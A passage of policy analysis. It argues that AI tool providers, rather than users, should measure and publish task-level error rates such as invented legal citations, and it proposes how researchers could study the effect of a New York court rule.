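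These arguments support a duty on providers to measure and publish errors by task much more than a duty on users to "understand the limitations" of a tool. Published error measurements give users information they could not produce themselves. The duty on users adds no information, and it is fair only if someone has already measured those limitations. Williams points to electronic discovery, in which software searches a fixed set of documents for those relevant to a lawsuit. Computing researchers developed ways to measure what share of the relevant documents such software finds, and courts have accepted the results for more than a decade. Open-ended legal writing is harder to score because lawyers may disagree about the right answer, but invented citations and misquoted sources can be counted.

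Each New York judge decides whether to adopt the model rule, so researchers could measure its effect on behaviour by comparing how the rate of invented citations changes in courtrooms with and without it. A fair comparison would also need the rates from before June 2026, because judges who have seen many bad filings may be more likely to adopt the rule. Researchers would also need to count the people, especially those without a lawyer, who stopped using AI for filings that it would have improved.
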